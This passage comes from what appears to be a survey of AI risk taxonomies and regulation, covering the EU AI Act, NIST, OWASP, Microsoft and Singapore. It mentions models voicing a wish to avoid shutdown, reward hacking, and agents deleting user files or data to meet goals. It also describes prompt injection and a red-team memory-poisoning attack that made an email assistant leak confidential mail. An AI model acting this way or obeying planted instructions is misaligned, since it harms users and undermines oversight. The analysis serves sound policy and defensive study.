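A search engine scores low on these because the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the literature review. A more agentic system would do all of this when given only the topic. Agentic autonomy, as defined earlier, combines underspecification with directness of impact. A factory robot may work for months without an operator, but it repeats a fixed task inside the factory, so Chan and colleagues would call it autonomous but not an agent.

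Chan and colleagues expected some harms to build up slowly. Their example was a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to raise rents across the United States, though none of its individual decisions looked important. They also feared that people would hand over so many decisions that power would shift away from humans altogether or concentrate in a few technology companies. They kept another category for harms "yet to be identified", where they discussed reward hacking and the pursuit of power. Other researchers had found some early evidence of the pursuit of power, since certain kinds of training made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or for avoiding shutdown, but Chan and colleagues warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

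In June, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified harms to whole societies by who was accountable. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure ends up on some branch. The questions can be asked in order:

1. Does one identifiable group bear the main responsibility for creating the technology? If not, the harm is *diffusion of responsibility*.
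2. Did its creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm is *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is *wilful indifference*.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is *criminal weaponisation*, and if so, *state weaponisation*.

Every harm has a place in this tree, but Critch and Russell pointed out that this proves little, because every harm would also have a place if harms were sorted by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They wanted the tree to help people notice neglected risks, especially those with no single culprit. Their real-world example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They argued that Yampolskiy's grid handles such a case badly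 because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention.

The tree has a limitation too, because totals for its categories would show what a system's makers had expected but not whether the system had acted by itself. An agent that causes a disaster while pursuing a badly chosen goal would probably count as "worse than expected", as would a popular product that turns out to be bad for its users.

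The same month, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave such systems a category of their own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of catastrophe, each with its own kind of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). The rogue category covers systems that exploit flaws in their stated goals or whose goals drift over time.

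### Old headings with new contents

These four causes closely match Yampolskiy's from 2015, though what they cover has changed. Yampolskiy used "environment" for cosmic rays and signals from space, while Hendrycks and colleagues used it for competition that pushes companies and armies to hand decisions to AI too quickly.

The first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025 and 2026, both divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the 2026 edition covers fewer harms under these headings. It dropped bias from "malfunctions", which kept unreliable systems and loss of control. The other harms it dropped, such as those involving privacy and copyright, had been under "systemic risks". A comparison of the main headings alone would miss these changes, and counts of malfunctions based on the two editions would not be comparable because they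 would include different harms.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides loss of control more finely, into sudden and gradual kinds. The gradual kind resembles the slow transfer of decisions that Chan and colleagues described. A safety test on a single model might catch a system that suddenly resists its operators, but it would be little help in detecting that a society has gradually stopped making its own decisions. Chin also compared many of the existing lists and judged their choice of categories "fairly subjective".

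### When researchers named autonomy and officials adopted it

The early schemes partly anticipated autonomous systems, although they are often said to have missed them. Of Chan and colleagues' four properties, official schemes covered directness of impact early, through Singapore's three degrees of human involvement and Canada's choice between partial and full automation. Canada's question about judgement or discretion comes close to underspecification. Neither scheme covered systems that pursue a goal through a long series of steps they have planned themselves.

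The wider idea that people might lose control of AI took longer to reach official lists. The dates are as follows:

| Date | Document | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Yampolskiy | Listed systems that become dangerous independently |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Named growing autonomy as a reason to expect worse accidents |
| January 2019 | Singapore's first framework | Graded human involvement in decisions |
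| February 2023 | Chan and colleagues | Defined four properties of agency |
| September 2024 | China's national framework, first edition | Included uncontrollable AI as a future risk |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Made loss of control one of four systemic risks |
| January 2026 | Singapore's framework for agents | Dealt with agents separately |

Official recognition of loss of control therefore came roughly eight years after Amodei and colleagues' paper. Singapore's framework for agents came just under three years after Chan and colleagues described agents' properties. The exact gap depends on what counts as adoption. The EU's AI Act, for instance, mentioned problems of control in its 2024 preamble but gave them no risk tier. Adoption is hard to date for the voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology because, as Chin notes,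 it describes the qualities of trustworthy AI and prescribes no particular types of risk.

In early 2023, while officials were still drafting, Chan and colleagues wrote that neither the EU's proposed AI Act nor Britain's plans covered the development of agentic systems. The EU proposal sorted systems by the data they used and where people deployed them, and Britain was regulating applications sector by sector. PwC and David Leslie had touched on the problem even earlier. Drafters could therefore have known about the risk from autonomy, but they left it out for most of this period.

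### The case for waiting

A paper's publication date shows only that its ideas were available by then. An official in 2019 could reasonably have argued that research papers contained many ideas, including AI from outer space, and that nobody could tell which ones would matter. The leading agents at the time played games or controlled simulated robots, so detailed rules for them might have been a poor fit for the language-model agents of 2025.

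Chan and colleagues acknowledged a reasonable argument that agents would arrive slowly: AI researchers had been too optimistic before, language models planned badly, and many deployed systems didn't work. They replied that larger models trained on more data would probably become more agentic without a major breakthrough, and that companies had strong financial reasons to release them even if they failed often. They did not promise that much more capable agents would come soon. Agents were in common use about two years later, so their forecast was, if anything, cautious.

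Records of actual harm partly support the case for waiting. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that researchers emphasise with 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected from news reports by January 2025. Researchers were mainly concerned with governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. More than half involved the technical problems that developers tend to report, such as bias and model limitations. Regulators who had followed the researchers' priorities might have neglected harms that people were already suffering.

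The comparison is weaker evidence about agents, because the data stop just as agents were coming into wide use and a journalist can't report a slow loss of control as a single event. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which neither researchers nor developers had emphasised. Both had been on research lists for years, and Brundage and colleagues had written a report about malicious use, so listing a risk doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to it.

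The argument for waiting applies most strongly to legal duties, which cost money and are hard to write for a technology that barely exists. Chan and colleagues suggested barring systems above some level of agency from sectors such as energy and health care, but they also said that researchers still needed ways to measure agency, so a regulator couldn't have enforced such a rule in 2023. Adding a category with no duties attached would have been much cheaper. DeepMind's researchers had shown how to do this in 2021 with their "anticipated" label. A government could have listed autonomous action the same way, then moved it to "observed" when the first agents began to cause trouble.

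## The European Union's risk tiers and the arrival of general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, some months before DeepMind researchers published their list of language-model risks and more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. The proposal graded AI systems by the harm they could do, as Germany's Data Ethics Commission had, but its grades would bind every company selling AI in the European Union. The typical AI product at the time did one job, and legislators had to add a second classification for general-purpose models before they finished the law.

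### Four tiers and eight areas

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sorted AI systems into tiers mainly by the use their providers intended. The top tier was a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could go on sale if their providers met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In the third tier, people had to be told that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The proposal added no new duties for other systems, such as spam filters and video games.

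A system could be in two tiers at once. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for instance, would be high-risk and would also have to identify itself as a chatbot.

There were two routes into the high-risk tier. One was for AI in products that already needed an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. The other was Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. All eight areas survived the negotiations, though legislators changed some of the uses within them:

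| Area | A use listed in 2021 | A change by the final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | Emotion recognition added |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies | Digital infrastructure added |
| Education | Deciding who gets a place | Detection of cheating in exams added |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Little change |
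| Essential services | Credit scoring | Pricing of life and health insurance added |
| Law enforcement | Predicting reoffending | Detection of deepfakes removed |
| Migration and borders | Examining visa applications | Checks on travel documents removed |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges research the law | Systems meant to influence votes added |

The European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions a "single future-proof definition of AI", and the proposed definition has held up fairly well. It already included "content" among the things an AI system can produce, more than two years before the OECD added the word to its own definition. ChatGPT would therefore have counted as AI under the 2021 text, but it was harder to decide which risk tier it belonged in.

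### A model with no intended purpose

The hiring tool described earlier runs on a general-purpose model, whose developer sells access to it for drafting, translating and writing code, and may never mention recruitment. If lawmakers classify the model by its developer's description, it has no listed use and therefore no high-risk duties, even though only the developer knows how it was trained. Classifying it by what customers might do with it would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, and its developer would have to prepare for uses in visa decisions, exam marking and the electricity grid, even if most customers only wanted translations.

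In November 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise text of the AI Act that rewrote the article on high-risk classification, updated Annex III, and added an article on general-purpose systems (Council of the EU, 2021). Under the new article, selling a general-purpose system would not in itself bring it under the Act, but a company that gave the system a purpose covered by the Act would take on the Act's duties.

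A year later the Council had moved the other way. Its position of December 2022 applied high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had decided how to adapt them. A developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in the system's instructions. Ministers adopted the position six days after ChatGPT's release, so officials had been working on the problem before most of the public had seen such a system.

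The Parliament's position of June 2023 changed the unit of classification by placing duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used them. Developers would have to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

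The final Act, in force since August 1, 2024, keeps the 2021 tiers for AI systems and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, though some open-source models are exempt. A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering.

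The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that meets it one year may fall short the next. Legislators added a fixed threshold that companies could check. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. When negotiators agreed on this figure in December 2023, probably only a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, had reached it.

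### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate its total with a short formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

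Meta published the necessary figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is therefore almost four times the threshold. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 as a first test of whether a model is general-purpose. The table shows the formula's results for Llama, two models that the Commission describes without naming, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula uses the smaller number.

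| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below both thresholds |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion in use | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |

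The lower threshold of 10^23 training operations has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The formula works best for large language models that use all their parameters on every token. Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Either way, the estimate may be off by up to 30%.

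### How well the number has tracked ability

More computation has generally produced better models when developers used similar methods, but it is a much less reliable way to compare models made with different methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 51.1% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. It also did better in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 and was trained with less than a tenth as much computation. The Act's presumption therefore put the model that did worse on these tests in the stricter class. This is a single pair of models, and DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, but it shows how quickly better training methods can make a fixed computation threshold unreliable.

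The threshold also became less selective. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large models, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. Some of these were no longer close to the best.

The rules on what computation developers must count leave another way to stay below the threshold, in addition to those *Beyond Training* described. Developers must include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later discard. But they can leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. A company could therefore use far more than 10^25 operations to train a large model, distil much of its ability into a small one, and report only the small model's own training.

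The European Commission concedes that training computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It says this about its lower threshold, but the objection applies to both thresholds. The Commission defends the measure as practical because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate before training begins. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future.

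The Act also allows a model's classification to be corrected in either direction. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission accepts that the level needed to count as most advanced will rise over time. It will not accept the argument that good safeguards have made the model safe, because the provider still has to keep those safeguards working. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it decides that the model's abilities or reach are equivalent. The criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of business users.

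This seems a reasonable way to use a rough measure, as long as somebody does the second check. The presumption applies automatically to large training runs, but officials have to notice a small, unusually capable model and build a case.

### Two attempts to sort real systems

The older tiers have had problems of their own. In March 2023, while negotiations continued, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reported a test of the draft rules. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library and tried to place each one:

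| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could have been anywhere between 18% and 58%, above the 5 to 15% the Commission had expected. Systems for some business functions were easier to classify than others. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven out of ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

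Most of the trouble came from the drafts' wording. Annex III covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, but the reviewers couldn't tell when a recommendation counted as an allocation. They also couldn't tell whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police, or whether software that predicts when a machine will break down is a "safety component" of that machine.

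These were mostly ordinary predictive systems, the kind the tiers were written for, so the 40% figure is better evidence of unclear drafting than of ageing. It may also be somewhat high. appliedAI wanted rules that would not slow companies down, and it reported that most of the unclear cases seemed potentially low-risk in its discussions with EU institutions.

appliedAI's sister institute later built the 106 cases into a larger collection, the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), with 641 systems. This collection soon aged as well. Reviewers had classified the systems in 2023, before the final Act exempted some narrow tasks within Annex III, so anyone using the database now has to check whether an exemption applies.

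After the Act became law, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* reported a bigger test, covering 2,451 uses of AI collected from the websites of 628 German start-ups. A language model classified the uses first, and people reviewed the results. Sixty-nine of the companies (11%) could not be classified. Of the other 559, 25.4% had a high-risk use, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% were low-risk. None had a banned product.

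The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's estimate, but its figure is a share of companies, while the Commission estimated a share of AI applications. The institute gave each company the tier of its riskiest product. With about four uses per company, one high-risk product is enough to put all of a start-up's work in that tier. The institute also ignored the exemptions for narrow tasks, and both choices raise its figure.

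The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is also hard to interpret, because the samples and methods differ. Some of the remaining cases were unclear because the descriptions were too short, and others because the tier depended on the customer. The same document-analysis tool, for example, can be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. The appliedAI Institute questions the Act's assumption that every use has one "intended purpose", and asks for guidance on products with several purposes and on systems made of several agents. Among its 111 generative AI start-ups, 59% had transparency duties as their highest tier and 13% were high-risk. The transparency tier was a fairly minor part of the 2021 proposal, but it is becoming the usual tier for products built on language models.

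The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk tier in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for the final version. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) describes them as general principles with a non-exhaustive list of examples. The guidelines should settle some of the cases that appliedAI could not classify, although Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes that they don't change the law.

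### The four systemic risks

The compute threshold tells a developer that its model may be dangerous but not what the danger is. For that, there is a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which came out in July 2025. A company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

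- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model helps someone carry out an attack with such weapons, or cause an accident.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model makes large or sophisticated cyberattacks possible, for instance on a power grid.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

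The developer sets the levels at which each risk becomes unacceptable, much as leading companies already did in their own safety policies.

The four are narrower than the Act's account of systemic risk. Its preamble, as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), also mentions major accidents, harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It refers to models "making copies of themselves" and to the ability to control physical systems, so the legislators clearly knew about autonomous systems in 2024.

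*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* draws 13 categories from 86 academic documents. The Code's four risks match parts of the categories for control, security, warfare and information. Discrimination, the economy, the environment and the concentration of power are among those with no named place in the Code. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a developer that found evidence of discrimination on a huge scale could not simply ignore it. But it would have to raise the subject itself, whereas the Code requires it to assess cyber offence every time. (The 13 categories record what academics discuss, without judging how plausible each risk is, so a missing category isn't necessarily a mistake.)

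Loss of control became an official risk category, but only for the most advanced models. No equivalent category covers systems built on smaller models, whatever those systems have permission to do.

### Where an agent falls

The Act's definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy", but none of the four tiers depends on how much autonomy a system has. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* confirms that agents are not a separate category. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient.

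Both tracks can therefore apply. The developer of a model with systemic risk must consider how it behaves as an agent. The provider of the finished agent must obey the bans, including the one on harmful manipulation, and meet the high-risk requirements if the agent's intended use is on the list. The provider must also tell people they are dealing with AI, although according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, this duty does not cover an agent that only interacts with other machines.

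The European Commission calls its views on AI agents "only preliminary". In *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, was still assessing the new risks agents pose.

Annex III classifies systems by the subject of their decisions and has no entry for a system that can do irreversible damage in an ordinary setting. Two cases described earlier show this gap. The hypothetical hospital agent moved forty patients to later dates. Annex III includes emergency triage but not routine appointments, so the high-risk duties would probably not apply to the agent unless it counted as a medical device. The agent that deleted a Reddit user's home directory was working on a personal computer, which is not a listed use either.

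Under the Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider. But if a manager tells an AI office assistant to "deal with the applications in my inbox" and it ranks the candidates, nobody has knowingly turned it into a recruitment tool. A regulator could still hold the employer responsible because the manager gave the instruction, but the employer would have none of the documentation that a recruitment tool needs. The assistant's vendor would not have to supply it either if the vendor's terms clearly ruled out high-risk use. The Council's 2022 text contained a similar exemption.

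Critics had anticipated the difficulty, including Chan and colleagues in early 2023. The Commission's answer is legally correct. The Act's definitions cover agents, but agents often fall in a tier with few duties.

### The Digital Omnibus of July 2026

National Law Review calls the Digital Omnibus on AI the first substantive amendment to the Act. Its official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since July 27, 2026. The largest change is a delay:

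| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The central tier of the 2021 proposal was delayed for administrative reasons. The technical standards that companies need were late, and many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies were not set up on time. The tier will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission published the proposal.

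A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. How long will probably depend on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change.

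The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms that had troubled appliedAI's reviewers. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The two additions to the banned practices responded to a change in technology. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The preamble refers to the widespread use of "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked.

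A ban based on intended use would have covered those apps but missed a general image generator that makes the same pictures on request. Legislators therefore added a second test, under which a provider also breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or abilities and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. A person or company using the system breaks the law only if they use it for the purpose of making such images, so generating one by accident is not an offence.

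This rule classifies systems by their harm, intended use, capabilities, and quality of safeguards together. It suits general-purpose systems better than Annex III does, and legislators could have written a similar rule for agents. For example, a provider might have to show reasonable safeguards if its agent could foreseeably delete a customer's files.

The Omnibus mentions agents only in a list of codes. Authorities use these codes to record which kinds of AI an outside body is competent to assess before it can inspect high-risk systems. The last code, AIH 0401, is a catch-all for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another code covers generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models, and the Commission says most agents are systems of this kind. The two codes therefore overlap, and a body that inspects such agents could reasonably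 apply for either.

### Who can change the lists

Different parts of the classification have different amendment procedures. Parliament and the Council must pass a new law to add a banned practice, as they did in July. The Commission can change some other parts by a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts itself, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Its powers to adopt these acts under the original Act run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either institution opposes the renewal.

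| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Changed by July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council | Yes, two added |
| Uses within Annex III's areas | Commission | No |
| Annex III's eight areas | Parliament and Council | No |
| The 10^25 threshold | Commission | No |
| Codes for inspectors | Commission | New in July 2026 |

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It could add agents that alter employees' records, because employment is one of those areas, but it could not create a new area for agents that act without approval. The Commission has to review the list of uses every year, but its first report on whether the Act needs new areas is not due until August 2028.

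There is no sign that the Commission has used its powers over either Annex III or the compute threshold. For Annex III this is understandable, because a newly added use would carry no duties until December 2027. But the duties tied to the threshold have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

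## Risk lists for generative AI and then for agents, 2023 to 2026

EU legislators responded to general-purpose models by adding rules to a law they had not yet finished. Standards bodies and security groups write voluntary documents that they can supplement at any time, and they mostly responded to new technology by publishing new lists alongside the old ones. By the end of 2026, a company with a single AI agent could consult at least six of these documents.

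### Seven qualities, then twelve risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The framework describes seven qualities of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It doesn't list risks, so each company decides for itself what could go wrong.

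These seven qualities have aged little because they are so general. An agent that deletes the wrong files is neither reliable nor safe, so NIST did not have to revise the list to cover it. But an engineer who worked through the list in 2023 might never have asked what would happen if a system could delete files.

A companion volume of July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, is more specific. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which shares its main title with the original framework, lists twelve risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. That wording puts old and new risks in one list. Comparing them with the earlier schemes separates them roughly as follows:

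| Risk in the profile | Old or new |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities | New as a separate category |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Mostly new, because image generators made fake sexual images easy to produce |
| Intellectual property | Mostly new, though DeepMind's 2021 list covered cheap substitutes for artists' work |
| Confabulation | New name for confident false statements |
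| Human-AI configuration | New name for over-reliance on AI and attachment to it |
| Information integrity | New name for misinformation and disinformation |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Old, plus the effect of many organisations using the same model |
| Information security | Old, plus models that help attackers |
| Value chain and component integration | Old, since bank supervisors already expected checks on purchased models |
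| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Old, in DeepMind's list as toxicity |
| Data privacy | Old |
| Environmental impacts | Old, also in DeepMind's list |

NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. It applied this rule loosely. It included the weapons category even though it cited research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine, and it acknowledged that existing tools lacked some of the abilities it described.

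Loss of control did not get the same treatment. NIST's April 2024 draft included mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under "Human-AI configuration", but the definition in the final profile has neither. NIST therefore knew about systems that pursue the wrong goal. It did say that future versions might add risks as evidence appeared.

### Two editions of the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit whose top-ten list of flaws in web applications has guided programmers for two decades. In August 2023, it published a similar list for applications built on large language models. The second edition, dated 2025, came out in November 2024.

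| 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | Same place |
| 2. Insecure output handling | 5. Improper output handling | Renamed, lower |
| 3. Training data poisoning | 4. Data and model poisoning | Wider |
| 4. Model denial of service | 10. Unbounded consumption | Now includes runaway costs |
| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3. Supply chain | Higher |
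| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Higher |
| 7. Insecure plugin design | – | Dropped |
| 8. Excessive agency | 6. Excessive agency | Higher and expanded |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | Different focus |
| 10. Model theft | – | Dropped as a separate entry |
| – | 7. System prompt leakage | New |
| – | 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | New |

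Prompt injection, which stayed at the top, means planting instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them because it cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's.

The entries closest to a particular product design changed most. "Plugin" was OpenAI's word for add-ons that connected ChatGPT to other services, and OpenAI withdrew them in 2024. Developers still connected models to tools, so the danger remained after the category's name was out of date. Of the two new entries, one covers the databases that many developers had begun using to find relevant documents for a model, and the other covers the hidden instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave.

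Under "overreliance", the fault lay with users who trusted a model too much, whereas the starting point for "misinformation" is the model's false output. Anyone comparing incident totals across the two editions would have to decide whether to count the two categories as the same risk.

A list limited to ten entries also has to drop an entry whenever it adds one. OWASP dropped model theft as a separate entry in 2024, although such theft continued. It moved part of the risk into "unbounded consumption", because an attacker can copy much of a model's behaviour by sending it enormous numbers of questions.

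### How "excessive agency" became ten entries

OWASP used "excessive agency" for systems that can do more than their job requires. It gave three causes: too many functions, too many permissions, and too much autonomy. For example, a tool for reading documents may also be able to delete them, may log in with an account that can change everyone's files, or may delete a file without asking the user. The entry applied whether an attacker had tricked the model or the model had made a mistake.

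This was a good description of an agent's dangers in 2023, when few people used agents. But one entry had to cover every way that such a system could go wrong. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*:

| Agentic entry | What happens | Closest entry in the 2025 language-model list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions change the agent's goal | Prompt injection |
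| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Excessive agency |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses access it should not have | Excessive agency |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from outside is malicious or faulty | Supply chain |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code | Improper output handling |
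| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in its memory affects later decisions | Data and model poisoning |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through many agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Misinformation |
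| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and does harm | None |

Seven of the ten entries closely resemble entries in the older list. Two of the other three concern groups of agents, which there was little reason to cover in a list about single applications.

### Microsoft's new and existing failures

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*. The taxonomy classifies each failure by whether it affects security or safety, and by whether it is *novel* or *existing*. Novel failures are ones the team had not seen in AI systems other than agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems, but agents make them more likely or more harmful.

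The novel failures include an attacker's agent posing as a trusted one and an organisation forgetting how to do the work it has delegated. The existing failures include hallucination, bias, excessive agency and misinterpretation of instructions.

Failures that the taxonomy lists as existing can still be serious, and a company that read only the "novel" half would miss them. The red team demonstrated one, memory poisoning, by sending an email assistant a message with a hidden instruction for it to store in memory. The assistant later forwarded confidential messages to the attacker. The attack worked in 40% of attempts, and in more than 80% after the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying.

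The difference between novel and existing failures can be small. In one novel failure, an agent puts its goal ahead of safety. For example, an agent that must keep adding entries to a database runs low on storage and deletes earlier entries to make room. If it had deleted them because it misread a request, the failure would be classed as an existing one, although the owner would have lost the same data.

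### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's first framework guided companies on how closely a person should supervise an AI decision. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is also voluntary and guides companies in assessing what an agent can do. They consider how sensitive the agent's data is, which outside systems it can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, whether anybody can undo its actions, how much autonomy it has, and how complex its task is.

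The Singapore framework lists five bad outcomes: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Most are familiar risks described in terms of "actions", where an older list would have used "decisions" or "outputs".

The framework also partly addresses the problem of systems that act too fast for a person to approve every step. It says companies should choose checkpoints, such as payments or permanent deletions, where the agent must wait for approval. This works only if someone has identified the dangerous steps beforehand. The framework warns that reviewers may come to trust the agent and approve its requests out of habit.

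### US documents on "Super Intelligence"

NIST began its own programme on agents in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes work on security, identity, and compatibility between agents from different suppliers. The law firm Pillsbury says that NIST also asked for public comments on how to secure agents, and that the initiative could eventually influence government purchasing and the supervision of regulated industries.

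After an executive order appeared in the Federal Register on October 2, US agencies began to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies they had previously called artificial intelligence. The term includes systems that aren't smarter than people, such as a bank's simple chatbot. Anyone looking for official guidance on AI now has to search for both terms.

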